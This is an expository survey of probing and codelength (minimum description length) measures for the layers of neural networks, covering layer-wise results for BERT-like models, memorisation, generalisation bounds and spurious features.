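A score computed without labels, such as entropy, ranks the layers the same way for every property, even though the best layer depends on the property. Rizwan and colleagues found that linear probes recovered token identity best from the earliest layers, where performance on tasks about meaning was still weak, so no single ranking can be right for both. Such scores may help narrow down the layers when labels are scarce, but choosing among the remaining layers for a particular property requires labels.

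Brain recordings could substitute for labels. In *Brain-Language Model Alignment*, López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) reviewed 25 studies that compared language models with fMRI scans, which track brain activity through blood flow. Most of the studies fitted a linear map from a model's features to the scans, which amounts to a linear probe with brain activity as its target. The review concludes that the results support an advantage for intermediate layers.

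### Decodable and used information

None of these measures shows whether the network uses the information. Suppose a property is encoded along one direction of a layer's features, and no later computation depends on that direction. The property can have a very short code, yet removing it would not change the network's output.

In Alain and Bengio's experiments on handwritten digits, the error rate of linear probes fell from 8% to 2% across the random layers of an untrained network. The network's final layer was also random, so the network could not have been using the information the probes found to recognise digits.

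A long code doesn't prove that the network ignores a property either. In the earlier example, a linear probe on layer 5 can't detect whether the signs of two entries agree, but layer 6 uses those entries to compute their product. To test whether a network uses a property, a researcher has to change the features that carry it and check whether the output changes. Probes only read the features, so a short codelength is at most a reason to try such an experiment on that layer.

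### The measures side by side

| Measure | Inputs needed | Costs counted | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-probe accuracy | Features, labels and a held-out set | None | Ignores how many labels the probe needed |
| Selectivity | The same, plus a random tag for each word | Memorising, through the control task | Rises when words become harder to recognise |
| Mutual information | The true distribution, or a strong probe as an estimate | None | Cannot separate layers linked by a reversible step |
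| V-information | Features, labels and a family of probes | The limits of the family | Assumes unlimited data and perfect training |
| Conditional probing | The same, plus baseline features | The limits of the family | Depends on the baseline, and differences can be tiny |
| Accuracy–complexity frontier | Features, labels and dozens of probes for each layer | Complexity of the probe, on its own axis | May not give a ranking |
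| Entropy, curvature and invariance | Features only, plus altered inputs for invariance | None | Same score for every property |
| Codelength | Features, labels and a training procedure | Learning the probe, in bits | Depends on the number of labels and the probe |

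## What codelength has shown about the layers of trained models

Few studies since ELMo have computed a codelength for every layer of a network, and most of those examined BERT and similar language models. In the best-documented cases, codelength falls over the first layers, reaches a minimum in the middle and rises again towards the output. It follows different patterns for other labels and networks.

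### Curves that fall and then rise

*Not All Models Localize Linguistic Knowledge in the Same Place* (Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and colleagues, 2021) compared three models, each with 12 layers above its embeddings (layer 0) and 768-number vectors. BERT was trained to fill in hidden words, XLNet to predict the words of a sentence in shuffled order, and ELECTRA to detect whether another network had replaced a word. The labels came from five tasks in Tenney and colleagues' suite. The probe projected each token's vector to 256 numbers and learned how to weight the tokens of a phrase.

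The table gives online codelengths in kilobits of 1,024 bits. For each model, it lists the codelength at layer 0, the best layer (with the layer number in brackets) and layer 12.

| Task | Labels | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 203,919 | 186.7, 73.3 (8), 101.1 | 223.1, 79.1 (6), 154.1 | 176.0, 69.2 (8), 82.1 |
| Entities | 128,738 | 62.6, 31.1 (9), 33.5 | 56.2, 33.9 (4), 48.4 | 60.1, 31.1 (6), 37.2 |
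| Semantic roles | 598,983 | 445.7, 253.7 (7), 308.5 | 511.4, 265.5 (4), 420.9 | 438.4, 244.8 (7), 283.5 |
| Coreference | 207,830 | 74.2, 44.3 (9), 49.6 | 76.6, 51.1 (9), 72.1 | 74.4, 34.5 (10), 42.7 |
| Relations | 6,851 | 18.9, 9.4 (9), 11.1 | 17.1, 9.6 (10), 12.2 | 17.4, 8.4 (8), 11.0 |

In all fifteen curves, layer 0 has the longest code and some middle layer has the shortest. Where a curve falls, the probe learns the labels more easily from each layer than from the one before. Either the tokens' vectors are gaining information from their context, or the network is putting information they already had into a simpler form. Where the curve later rises, the information may be lost or only harder to extract.

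Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the rise in codelength toward the last layer depends on the training objective. BERT and XLNet are trained to predict particular words, so their last layers may turn contextual vectors back into representations of single words. ELECTRA is trained to detect replaced words, so it needs context through the last layer. The results for dependencies fit this explanation. From the best layer to the last, codelength rises by 38% in BERT, 95% in XLNet and only 19% in ELECTRA. On entities, coreference and relations, however, it rises more in ELECTRA than in BERT. The study also includes only one model per objective, and the models differ in other ways, such as architecture.

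Fayyaz and colleagues report no controls with random labels or untrained copies of their models. In ELMo, untrained layers achieved part of the saving in codelength just by mixing neighbouring words, so mixing may also explain some of the fall in these codelength curves.

*Metaphors in Pre-Trained Language Models* (Aghazadeh, Fayyaz and Yaghoobzadeh, 2022) used probes with the same structure to predict whether a word was a metaphor. Its four English datasets had 3,838 to 28,096 training labels, half of them metaphors. On the largest dataset, the best compression ratios were 1.85 for BERT, 1.96 for RoBERTa and 2.05 for ELECTRA, compared with 1.05 for an untrained copy of BERT. The best layer was between 3 and 6 in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and dataset, and was layer 9 for BERT on one set of verbs. On the two smallest datasets, RoBERTa's compression improved again in its last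 layers.

The same study tested a possible reason for the early minimum. Detecting a metaphor requires information about two domains. In "We won the argument", the basic meaning of "won" comes from war, while the context is about arguing. In further probes, the domain of the basic meaning had its shortest codes in layers 2 to 6, while the code for the domain of the context generally became shorter with depth. Together, these opposite trends can produce a minimum in the middle layers.

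### Curves with other shapes

Gender labels gave the shortest code at the last layer. Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025), in *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, used the Bias in Bios dataset, which has 396,347 biographies labelled with the person's gender. They applied the online code to every layer of two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and Jina Embeddings, a model for document search, and to the same layers of untrained copies. Close to the output, the trained layers had longer codes than the untrained ones. The codelength then dropped, and the last layer had the shortest code in every model. The compression ratio there was 23.5 for the smaller BERT, which is 0.043 bits per label. (The paper's formula for the ratio is upside down, but its numbers follow the usual definition.)

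Zakizadeh and Pilehvar conclude that the models first suppress gender information and later rebuild it. The evidence for the later part is stronger, because the comparison with untrained layers shows that training made gender harder to extract at that depth. The early part is less clear. They report that compression starts high in the larger BERT but is almost absent in the first layers of the smaller one, which therefore has little to suppress.

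Fayyaz and colleagues also tested the smaller BERT, and its last layer was never the best. The difference must therefore come from the labels or from how the two studies built their vectors and probes. The gender label applies to a whole biography, while the other labels apply to words or phrases. Nobody has yet computed the curves for both kinds of label with the same probe.

In the time-series model Chronos, codelength was nearly the same in every decoder block. *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* tested the four decoder blocks and the output layer of the model's smallest version with sine waves from 2 to 250 Hz. Linear probes classified each wave's frequency as above or below a threshold, for seven different thresholds. The sampling rule allows at most about 84,700 distinct inputs across training, validation and testing. In all four blocks,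 the code was almost 100% shorter than the uniform code. It was longer at the output layer, especially for low frequencies, and accuracy there averaged 95.7%. With random labels, the code was no shorter than the uniform code, as expected.

When every block scores almost perfectly, the curve can't show which one is best, though harder labels might separate them. The paper reports no results for an untrained copy of the model, and random layers might separate pure sine waves almost as well. It attributes sharp drops in accuracy at 32, 160 and 224 Hz mainly to the way Chronos cuts its input into patches, which become identical at these frequencies. But the paper's sampling rule leaves at most 15 distinct inputs for each of these frequencies, compared with up to 511 for an odd frequency, so a shortage of examples could be part of the cause.

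Astrach and Pinter measured their word-form models at only two depths, in seven languages, using a probe with two hidden layers of 100 units. Features of single sounds, such as voicing in Turkish, had high compression ratios in the embeddings. Vowel harmony, which requires the vowels of a word to agree, had high ratios in the encoder's last layer. These results can't be compared to show the effect of depth, because the labels described single sounds in the embeddings and whole words in the last layer. Models trained only to copy words did at least as well as the inflection models on single sounds, so learning to inflect words wasn't necessary for these features.

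### What fine-tuning changes

Fine-tuning mostly lengthens the codes of the last layers. Fayyaz and colleagues fine-tuned their three models on MNLI, a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, and repeated the measurements. For dependencies, the code of the last layer grew from 101 to 115 kilobits in BERT, from 82 to 93 in ELECTRA and from 154 to 363 in XLNet. XLNet's last layer then had a longer code than its embeddings. The best layer stayed the same in XLNet and ELECTRA and moved from layer 8 to layer 7 in BERT.

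Fine-tuning can improve the middle layers. XLNet's best codelength fell from 33.9 to 33.0 kilobits for entities and from 51.1 to 49.9 for coreference. If codelength rises in the last layers of a fine-tuned model, that therefore doesn't mean the whole network has lost the property.

Zakizadeh and Pilehvar found the same pattern when they fine-tuned models to predict occupations from the biographies. Gender became much harder to extract, especially from the last layers, and often harder than from copies that were untrained before the same fine-tuning. They suggest that much of the gender bias in such systems may come from the added output layer. Researchers can't test this with codelengths of the features, because those don't depend on the output layer.

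They also tested methods for removing gender bias. The most effective was to train the larger BERT from the start on text with its gendered words replaced, which lowered the last layer's compression ratio from 23.1 to 12.0. Making the same replacements after the original training lowered the ratio only to 20.3. Even at 12.0, the code takes only 0.083 bits per label, about the same as for a well-calibrated probe that is right 99% of the time.

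Compression ratios exaggerate differences between layers that are already good. With two classes, an increase in the ratio from 20 to 23 saves less than 0.01 bits per label, while an increase from 1 to 2 saves half a bit. Plotting bits per label is a better way to judge how much a layer gains or loses.

### Telling a minimum from noise

Neighbouring layers of a transformer often have similar features, because each layer adds its result to the vector it receives. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) uses only every second layer of its language models for this reason. Neighbouring layers can therefore differ very little in codelength, and the layer with the shortest code may rank first only by chance.

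XLNet's best layer for coreference is layer 9, with 51.1 kilobits, but layers 6 and 7 are close behind at 51.4 and 51.5. If the difference between two layers has a standard deviation of 0.5 bits per label, the total difference over 207,830 labels has a standard deviation of about 0.23 kilobits. Layer 9's lead over layers 6 and 7 is less than two standard deviations, so it could be due to chance. The rise to 72.1 kilobits at layer 12 is far too large to be chance. These results suggest that codelength has a flat minimum from about layer 6 to layer 9 and then rises.

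The problem is worse on small datasets. On the metaphor dataset, which has 3,838 labels, the best layers save only about 250 to 320 bits compared with the uniform code. On the same assumption, the difference in codelength between two layers has a standard deviation of 31 bits. The best layers on this dataset (layer 4 for BERT, 6 for RoBERTa and 3 for ELECTRA) are therefore not evidence that the models differ.

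These estimates leave out variation in training the probe. Repeated runs include it:

1. Compute the whole curve in five runs, with data orders and seeds shared by all layers.
2. Use one or two further runs to pick a candidate for the best layer.
3. In each of the five runs, subtract the candidate's codelength from that of every other layer.
4. Average these differences over the runs. A layer is tied with the candidate if its average is within 2.8 standard errors of zero (the usual 95% limit for five runs).
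5. Report all the tied layers as the minimum.

Separate runs matter in the second step because the lowest of 13 noisy numbers tends to be too low. If one layer has a much shorter code than the layers on either side, the stored features and the probe's training are also worth checking before interpreting the dip.

Even a clear minimum in codelength doesn't show where the network uses a property. The Chronos study removed all linear information about whether a frequency was high or low from one or more layers and let the model continue the waves. The error in the frequency of its output increased by at most 2%, from 137.7 to 140.8 Hz. This was a weak test, however, because the model's output was already very inaccurate. According to the paper, the error would be only about 145 Hz if all frequency information were lost.

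### Comparing models

Comparing codelengths between two models, like comparing them between two layers, requires the same labels and measuring procedure. If the labels are on words, it also requires the same rule for combining the pieces of a split word.

**Depth.** Papers usually compare models with different numbers of layers by plotting relative depth. Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*, number the L layers from 0, multiply L − 1 by the chosen fraction and round down. At 60% depth, this gives layer 6 in a 12-layer model and layer 13 in a 24-layer model. Papers should say whether layer 0 is the embeddings, as it is for Fayyaz and colleagues, or the first layer above them. A deeper model also has more layers that could produce a low value by chance, so the check above is even more important for its best layer.

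Fayyaz and colleagues summarise each curve by its centre of gravity, the average layer number weighted by compression ratio. This varies little between curves because even the worst layers have substantial ratios. A flat curve over layers 0 to 12 would have a centre of 6, and the centres of all fifteen of their curves lie between 5.98 and 6.82. A clearer measure is the first layer to achieve 90% of the saving between layer 0 and the best layer. The table gives this layer for each model, with the centre of gravity in brackets.

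| Task | BERT | XLNet | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependencies | 5 (6.52) | 3 (6.11) | 6 (6.70) |
| Entities | 6 (6.55) | 3 (6.02) | 5 (6.36) |
| Semantic roles | 5 (6.32) | 3 (5.98) | 5 (6.36) |
| Coreference | 8 (6.53) | 4 (6.14) | 9 (6.82) |
| Relations | 8 (6.62) | 6 (6.42) | 8 (6.65) |

By both measures, XLNet makes the information available in earlier layers than BERT does on every task. Fayyaz and colleagues also conclude that ELECTRA holds its linguistic knowledge in deeper layers than BERT, but their results support this mainly for dependencies and coreference. For entities, BERT holds the knowledge deeper, and on the other two tasks the two models are almost the same. In the metaphor study, ELECTRA's best layer was never deeper than BERT's.

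The simplest way to control for width is to choose models of the same size. *Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) compares two speech models, both with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers. If the widths differ, the researcher can compute each curve twice, once with the original features and once after reducing every layer to the same number of dimensions. A conclusion that holds for both is unlikely to be due to width. The learned projection to 256 numbers in the study by Fayyaz and colleagues is not a substitute for this reduction, because the probe has to learn a larger projection for a wider layer.

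Results also depend on which vector within a layer is probed. Odonnat and colleagues trained more than 144,000 linear probes on eight places inside each layer of vision and language models. In the vision models, the activation inside the feedforward part gave the most accurate probe in 65% of 270 combinations of model and dataset, and the layer's usual output did in 6%. They measured accuracy, not codelength. Activation vectors are generally wider than the output, and a codelength would also reflect any extra labels that a probe needs to learn from them.

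Dividing a model's codelength by that of its untrained copy shows how much training helped. *Subspace Chronicles* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues, 2023) did this with the variational code for nine tasks at many stages of BERT's training. Its probe mixed all the layers, so the results don't show how codelength changes with depth, but they cover five copies of BERT trained from different random weights. Performance varied little between the copies, even though the probes picked out very different directions in the copies' vectors. Most layer-by-layer results come from a single trained copy of each model, so they can't show whether a small difference between two models would survive retraining.

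### Which patterns recur

For labels on words and phrases, a middle layer has a shorter code than the embeddings in ELMo and in every model in the two studies by Fayyaz, Aghazadeh and their colleagues. Codelength often rises again in the last layers, as it does in BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA, and Chronos's output layer also has longer codes than its blocks. Gender labels give the opposite result. Both studies that tested how fine-tuning affects different layers found that it changes the last layers most.

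Other patterns have been seen in only one model or task so far. XLNet's early minimum appears only for some labels, and its coreference and relations curves stay almost flat until layer 9 or 10. Untrained layers do better than trained ones over part of the gender curves. The other studies report nothing similar, but few of them probed untrained layers. The position of a minimum may also depend on the number of labeled examples, as Whitney and colleagues found for ELMo, and none of the later studies reports curves at several dataset sizes.

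As of December 2026, no one seems to have published codelengths for every layer of a large generative language model, a speech model or an image model. The layer-by-layer evidence for these models comes from other measures.

- **Large language models.** Odonnat and colleagues found that probing one fixed place at 60% depth gave, on average, 86% of the gain in accuracy available from the best layer and place. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) reports that information about a task given through examples becomes more compact over the early layers and then spreads out again, while untrained models show no such pattern. "Compression" there describes how tightly vectors cluster, so its values can't be converted into bits. *Evaluation Framework for Highlight Explanations of Context Utilisation in Language Models* does compute codelengths, but from the scores of explanation methods, not from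 layers.
- **Speech models.** *Understanding When and Where Self-Supervised Speech Models Learn Phonemes and Prosodic Cues* (2026) measured how well probes recognised speech sounds in HuBERT, a speech model whose pretraining has two stages, each with a separately initialised network. The best layer was layer 5 in the first network after 250,000 training steps. In the second network it was layer 9, after both 250,000 and 400,000 steps of its own. Probes with and without a hidden layer agreed on this. The best depth can therefore differ between two networks with the same number of layers.
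- **Image models.** Li and colleagues computed codelengths for whole encoders of several sizes. Larger ResNets trained with labels were no better than small ones, and the gains without labels were too small to be significant. For single layers there is only accuracy. Odonnat and colleagues found the best activations mostly in the second half of the network, and the best depth moved earlier when they tested the probes on increasingly corrupted images.

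## What codelength says about generalisation

Generalisation has three meanings here. A probe may predict labels it has not seen, the whole network may do as well on new examples as on its training data, or the network may keep doing well when the data changes. The online code directly measures how well the probe generalises, but it is much weaker evidence about the network. A careless measurement can even produce a very short code for a network that has only memorised its labels.

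### New examples for the probe

Every label after the first block serves as a test example, because a probe predicts it before training on it. Blier and Ollivier therefore attribute the online code's efficiency to the model's ability to generalise at each dataset size.

The codelength also limits the number of mistakes. If a probe gives a wrong class the highest probability, the true class has a probability of at most 1/2, so encoding the label takes at least 1 bit. The number of mistakes therefore cannot exceed the codelength in bits. For layer 1 of ELMo, the online code took 96 kilobits for 950,028 part-of-speech tags, so the probes got at most 10.3% of the tags wrong over the whole transmission. The limit is loose because the codelength covers the poor early probes and includes bits spent on correct but uncertain predictions. An ordinary probe trained on all the data was wrong on 2.5%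 of test words.

Codelength measures generalisation only to new examples from the same source. Shuffling the data makes the late blocks resemble the early ones, so a short code for newspaper sentences doesn't show that the same probe would work on transcribed speech. Codelength also measures how well the probe generalises, not the network's own output layer, which may use the features differently or not at all.

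A theorem about short descriptions links the variational code to generalisation. The code does not test the probe on unseen labels, because the probe has trained on every label the code encodes.

### The Occam bound

Suppose a researcher fixes a code for predictors before seeing any labels, and a particular predictor takes L bits in that code. With probability at least 1 − δ, its error rate on new examples exceeds its error rate on n training examples by at most

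√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

This is the Occam bound, named after the principle of preferring simple explanations. It holds for all predictors at once, so the researcher may choose one after looking at the labels. The proof has three steps:

1. For a single predictor chosen in advance, the chance that its training error is too low by more than ε is at most e^(−2nε²). This result is called Hoeffding's inequality.
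2. The researcher allows a total chance of failure δ and gives each predictor the part δ2⁻ᴸ. Because no codeword is the beginning of another, the shares 2⁻ᴸ add up to at most 1, and the total stays within δ.
3. Setting e^(−2nε²) equal to δ2⁻ᴸ and solving for ε gives the bound.

The table shows the bound for δ = 0.05. The first two rows use the one-entry rule and the memorised table from the example with 10,000 labels in two classes.

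| Predictor | L (bits) | Training labels | Gap in error rate at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-entry rule | 11 | 10,000 | 0.023 |
| Memorised table | 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.59 |
| A predictor with a short description | 2,000 | 100,000 | 0.083 |
| A predictor with a long description | 200,000 | 100,000 | 0.83 |

The one-entry rule was wrong on 5% of its training labels, so it should be wrong on at most 7.3% of new ones. The memorised table made no training errors, but an error limit of 59% on new labels is useless when guessing is wrong 50% of the time. A limit of 83% is also nearly useless, even with ten classes, where guessing is wrong 90% of the time.

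A predictor needs about 35 training examples for each bit of its description to guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points. The compressed 14-million-bit CIFAR-10 network would need about 485 million labelled images, but CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images. Blier and Ollivier also list a much shorter description of a network for MNIST. The network starts from random weights, and training adjusts only 290 numbers, which set how far the weights move in 290 random directions. At 32 bits each, these numbers take 9,280 bits, which gives a bound of 23 points on the gap. The same method needs 92,800 bits on CIFAR-10, which raises the bound to 80 points.

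L is the length of a predictor's description under a code fixed in advance. A layer's codelength can't simply replace L in the formula because it includes the data part, which describes labels rather than a predictor. The online code also has no codeword for the probe.

The model part of the variational code comes closer to bounding generalisation error, because it is the KL divergence between the learned distribution over probes, β, and a prior that Alice and Bob chose before training. PAC-Bayes theorems use this divergence in place of L. They bound the average error of probes drawn from β, not the error of one particular probe.

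For a probe on a frozen layer, the bound applies to the encoder and the probe together, as long as the encoder did not depend on the n labels. An encoder trained on other data is treated as fixed and adds nothing to L. If the encoder was trained on the same labels, L must also include the length of the encoder's description.

### Labels the network has already seen

The most serious error in measuring a layer is to encode labels that the network was trained on. Suppose a network learns 10,000 images with random labels in ten classes until it makes no mistakes. The labels take 33,219 bits with the uniform code, and almost certainly no code can do noticeably better. But the network has to separate the images by their random labels to give the right outputs, and its last layer may put all the images with the same label close together.

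A probe on that layer needs only a few labels to work out which group belongs to which class. If the first 100 labels take 332 bits and the rest take 0.05 bits each, the whole code takes 827 bits. The compression ratio is 40, even though the labels contain no pattern and the network can only guess the labels of new images.

This doesn't contradict the proof that random labels are incompressible, because Bob already had the features, and the encoder that produced them depends on the labels. If Alice had also sent the encoder, its description would have taken at least about 32,000 bits, since the complete message cannot be much shorter than 33,219 bits.

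Testing the probe on separate examples doesn't show how well the representation generalises if those examples also come from the network's training set. The network has already learned the labels in each block, even though the block is new to the probe. Held-out accuracy, V-information and EDL are misleading in the same way.

A trained network can expose random labels in this way. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained networks on CIFAR-10 images with random labels. In the last layers, the nearest neighbours of a training image tended to share its random label.

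Computing the codelength from examples the network did not see in training avoids this problem. For the random-label network, new images with new random labels would give no saving. A researcher who fine-tunes a language model should likewise keep some labelled texts out of fine-tuning and use those for the probe. Part-of-speech tags and similar labels are usually not a pretraining target, but annotated datasets on the internet can end up in a model's training text, so it is worth checking where the probe's labelled data came from.

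A useful test for memorisation compares two codelengths for each layer, one from examples the network trained on and one from an equal number of examples it did not train on. Both sets of examples should come from the same source, and both codelengths should use the same probe and block boundaries. If only the codelength for the training examples is short, the layer has memorised labels.

### Codes for the whole network

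Including the whole network in the code also avoids this problem, because no encoder is left out of the codelength. Blier and Ollivier did this on MNIST with the variational code, so their code for random labels was no shorter than the uniform code, even though the same network could fit those labels with ordinary training.

This experiment shows that a complete codelength can distinguish learning from memorising, but the network with the shortest code doesn't necessarily predict best. When Blier and Ollivier chose networks by variational codelength, the networks were smaller and predicted worse than those they would have chosen by held-out accuracy.

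Including the whole network in the online code means retraining the encoder as well as the output layer at every block boundary. This takes far more compute than training probes on stored features, but it ensures that no part of the network has trained on a label before that label is encoded.

### Regret and the generalisation gap

*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* provides the most direct evidence about whole networks. It tests whether regret, the model part of the online code, predicts the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's performance on training and test data.

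The study's main theorem is that expected regret is at least the expected description length of the trained weights. The code gives short codewords to weights that the training procedure often produces on these inputs when the labels vary, and long ones to weights that it rarely produces. If training involves chance, the description length excludes the bits that only record random choices, as in the bits-back argument.

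The theorem assumes that the trained network gives the training labels a probability at least as high as the probability of recovering them from the inputs and the trained weights. An underfitted network can violate this assumption because it gives the training labels a low probability. Strong memorisation can also violate it, because the weights then almost completely determine the labels. Nobody can check the assumption directly for a realistic network, so the study tests the theorem's prediction by experiment.

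The 540 networks in the CIFAR-10 experiment came from every combination of three depths, three batch sizes, three penalties on large weights, four seeds and five samples of 15,000 images. For each combination, the code used up to 40 blocks, and each network started from the previous network's weights. The table gives the Pearson correlation with the generalisation gap, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising line.

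| Measure | Gap in loss | Gap in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Regret | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Information in one layer's features and weights, combined | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.25 | 0.08 |

The correlations cover only networks with training accuracy above 85%. The values for the two information measures come from earlier work that used the same grid of settings.

The study found similarly strong correlations for 99 networks on CIFAR-100, with three clear outliers. The outliers had training accuracies below 25% because a heavy weight penalty had prevented them from learning. Their regret was negative, so it could not be an upper bound on any description length.

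Regret equals EDL plus n times the gap in loss, so a high correlation between regret and that gap is not very surprising. The experiment also shows that EDL varies too little between these networks to mask differences in the gap, and that the relation extends to error rates. The comparison omits a simpler estimate of the gap, the loss on the last block minus the final training loss.

Computing regret for whole networks is also slow. A single run typically took 6 to 12 hours on a data-centre GPU for CIFAR-10 and 8 to 16 hours for CIFAR-100.

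The study also uses regret to derive a limit on the number of test errors, but the limit rules out no possible number of errors. The proof uses a 2003 theorem by Blum and Langford, in which a fixed set of examples is randomly split into m for training and n for testing. To apply the theorem, the proof adds the bits needed to identify the split to the network's description.

That addition makes the bound useless. Suppose a predictor is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. A random split of the same examples and predictions would produce this outcome with probability 1/C, where C is the number of possible splits. The new bound excludes only outcomes whose probability is below a threshold that depends on regret and is at most δ/(2C). Since 1/C is above that threshold, the bound never excludes the case in which every test prediction is wrong, even if regret is zero.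 The same calculation works for predictors with some training errors. The evidence that regret predicts the gap therefore comes from the experiments.

The study computed regret only for whole networks, not for probes on single layers. Applying its result to probes would be misleading, because a probe's regret measures only how hard it is to learn the last step from features to labels. For example, the network trained on random labels has the largest possible generalisation gap, with no training errors and a 90% error rate on new images. Yet the regret of a probe on its last layer can be only a few hundred bits.

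### Where networks memorise

Reusing training labels wouldn't distort all layers equally, because networks memorise mostly in their later layers. Three studies support or complicate this claim, but none of them used codelength.

Stephenson, Padhy and colleagues (2021), in *On the Geometry of Generalization and Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image networks on data with some of the labels shuffled. They measured manifold capacity, which is roughly the number of classes per feature dimension that a linear classifier can split into two random groups. Capacity is higher when the vectors of each class form a small cloud that extends in few directions.

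They calculated capacity for the shuffled examples with both the wrong labels used in training and the true labels. At the epoch with the best test accuracy, capacity for the wrong labels was still near its theoretical minimum in every layer of VGG-16. Capacity for the true labels rose with depth, even though the network had never received those labels. By the end of training, this pattern had reversed in the later layers, where capacity for the wrong labels had risen sharply and capacity for the true labels had fallen. The early layers had hardly changed.

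Stephenson and colleagues confirmed the role of the later layers by resetting only the last convolutional layer of the fully trained network to its weights from an earlier epoch. The resulting network was more than 90% as accurate on test images as the best network from early stopping, although the three layers after the reset layer kept their final weights.

Anagnostidis and colleagues went further and made all the labels random. They measured accuracy with nearest-neighbour probes, which classify an image by the labels of the 20 training images with the most similar vectors. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 without altered copies of the images, accuracy on the true labels fell only from 36.9% to 34.3% in the first layer they list, but from about 40% to 12% in the embedding, the output of the main part of the network.

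The result was very different when training also used copies of each image altered by random cropping, flipping, colour changes and image blending. The table gives the accuracy of predicting the true labels from the embedding.

| Training | Accuracy of the nearest-neighbour probe |
|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 40.6% |
| Random labels, original images | 12.4% |
| Random labels, altered copies | 76.2% |
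| True labels, original images | 83.6% |
| True labels, altered copies | 91.3% |

The network trained with altered copies still learned every random label of the original images. It fitted them in the projector, a small network on top of the embedding, and the earlier layers did not fit them at all. Anagnostidis and colleagues explain that there were too many altered images to memorise one by one, so the network learned to give all versions of an image similar vectors. This also brought different images of the same kind of object closer together.

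In this network, the true labels would probably have a short code in the embedding, even though the network's own predictions were no better than guesses. A short code in a middle layer therefore doesn't show that the network generalises, even if the researcher measures it using only new images and true labels.

Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether true labels could be recovered from networks trained on partly random labels. For each class, their probe finds the main directions in which a layer's vectors lie. It then assigns a new image to the class whose directions make the smallest angle with the image's vector. They measured the probe's accuracy on test images with true labels.

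In one experiment on MNIST, random labels replaced about 72% of the training labels. The network classified 34% of test images correctly, but the probe reached over 80% from the later layers using the same corrupted labels. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, the network reached 25% and the probe about 75%. With partly corrupted labels, the best layer's probe was more accurate than the network in every combination of network and dataset except a ResNet-18 with 20% corruption. Five other kinds of probe had broadly similar accuracy.

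Part of this advantage may come from the images. When the MNIST network was trained on completely random labels, a probe trained on the true labels still reached 95% accuracy from the last hidden layer. But linear probes on Alain and Bengio's untrained network had an error rate of only 2% on handwritten digits, so high accuracy on MNIST may only mean that training did not destroy information in the pixels. On CIFAR-100, which is much harder, the probe reached 4% accuracy in the equivalent test.

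These results are compatible with memorisation in the later layers. In many of the networks, the probe on late layers almost perfectly reproduced the corrupted training labels and still did better than the network on new images. A layer can contain both memorised labels and a general pattern. A researcher could use codelength to separate the two by encoding three sets of labels from each layer: the corrupted labels of the training images, the true labels of those images and the true labels of new images.

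### Which feature a network uses

A network can do well on new examples from the same source but fail when the data changes, because it relied on a feature that predicted the label only in the original data. After fine-tuning to judge whether one sentence follows from another, BERT treated "the judge followed the lawyer" as following from "the lawyer followed the judge" because it relied on the shared words. In the training data, 90% of the examples with such an overlap were labelled as following.

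Probes can recover who did what to whom from BERT's vectors with over 90% accuracy, so the model had a better feature available. In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) proposed that which feature a model uses depends on how easy each feature is to learn and how many training examples contradict the unreliable one.

They call the feature that truly determines the label the target, and the one that merely accompanies it the spurious feature. Their measure is the relative codelength:

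codelength of the spurious feature / codelength of the target feature

A higher value means the target is easier to learn than the spurious feature. The first experiments used sequences of ten numbers and a small network trained from scratch. The spurious feature was always the presence of the number 2. The table lists online codelengths for 200,000 examples, so the uniform codelength is 200 kilobits.

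| Target feature | Codelength of the target (kilobits) | Codelength of the spurious feature (kilobits) |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 | 0.36 |
| The first two numbers are equal | 175.74 | 0.42 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are equal | 242.20 | 0.37 |
| The first and last numbers are equal | 397.64 | 0.37 |

Two of the codes are longer than the uniform one, because the early networks overfitted and made confident mistakes.

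Each example in the initial training data had both features or neither, so the network had no reason to prefer one. The researchers then replaced some examples with sequences that had only the spurious feature. When the target was the presence of a 1, replacing 0.1% of the data was enough for the network to stop making errors on such sequences. When the target was equality of the first and last numbers, the network still relied on the spurious feature even when these sequences made up a large share of the data.

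Lovering and colleagues repeated the test with BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, T5 and a simpler network on 20 sets of artificial English sentences. The target feature was whether a sentence followed a grammatical rule, and the spurious features included its length and the presence of certain words. Relative codelength and the number of contradicting examples again predicted which feature the models used.

However, these codelengths come from training the whole network, with no weights frozen. Each one measures how quickly the network learns a feature, not how easily a probe reads it from a layer. The experiments are evidence that codelength predicts what a network will learn, but they don't show that a frozen layer's codelength predicts this equally well.

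In *What they do when in doubt*, Kharitonov and Chaabouni (2021) also used description length to study which rules sequence-to-sequence networks favour. They found description length to be a sensitive measure in all their experiments.

Relative codelength also predicts a model's behaviour in reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), Cruz, Pona and colleagues trained GPT-2 to continue film reviews. They rewarded it for positive text if the prompt had the target feature and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10 and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating.

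When no training prompt separated the two features, the average reward on prompts with only one of them rose with relative codelength. Harder targets also required more contradicting examples. The model did not earn a high reward on prompts with only the spurious feature until these examples made up 1% of the training data in one task, 5% in another and 50% in a third.

Training included no prompts with only the target feature, and the results on such prompts were mixed. For most of the harder targets, GPT-2 didn't learn the right rule even when many examples contradicted the spurious one. Cruz and colleagues left out runs where training failed on prompts with neither feature, and they tested only one spurious feature at a time.

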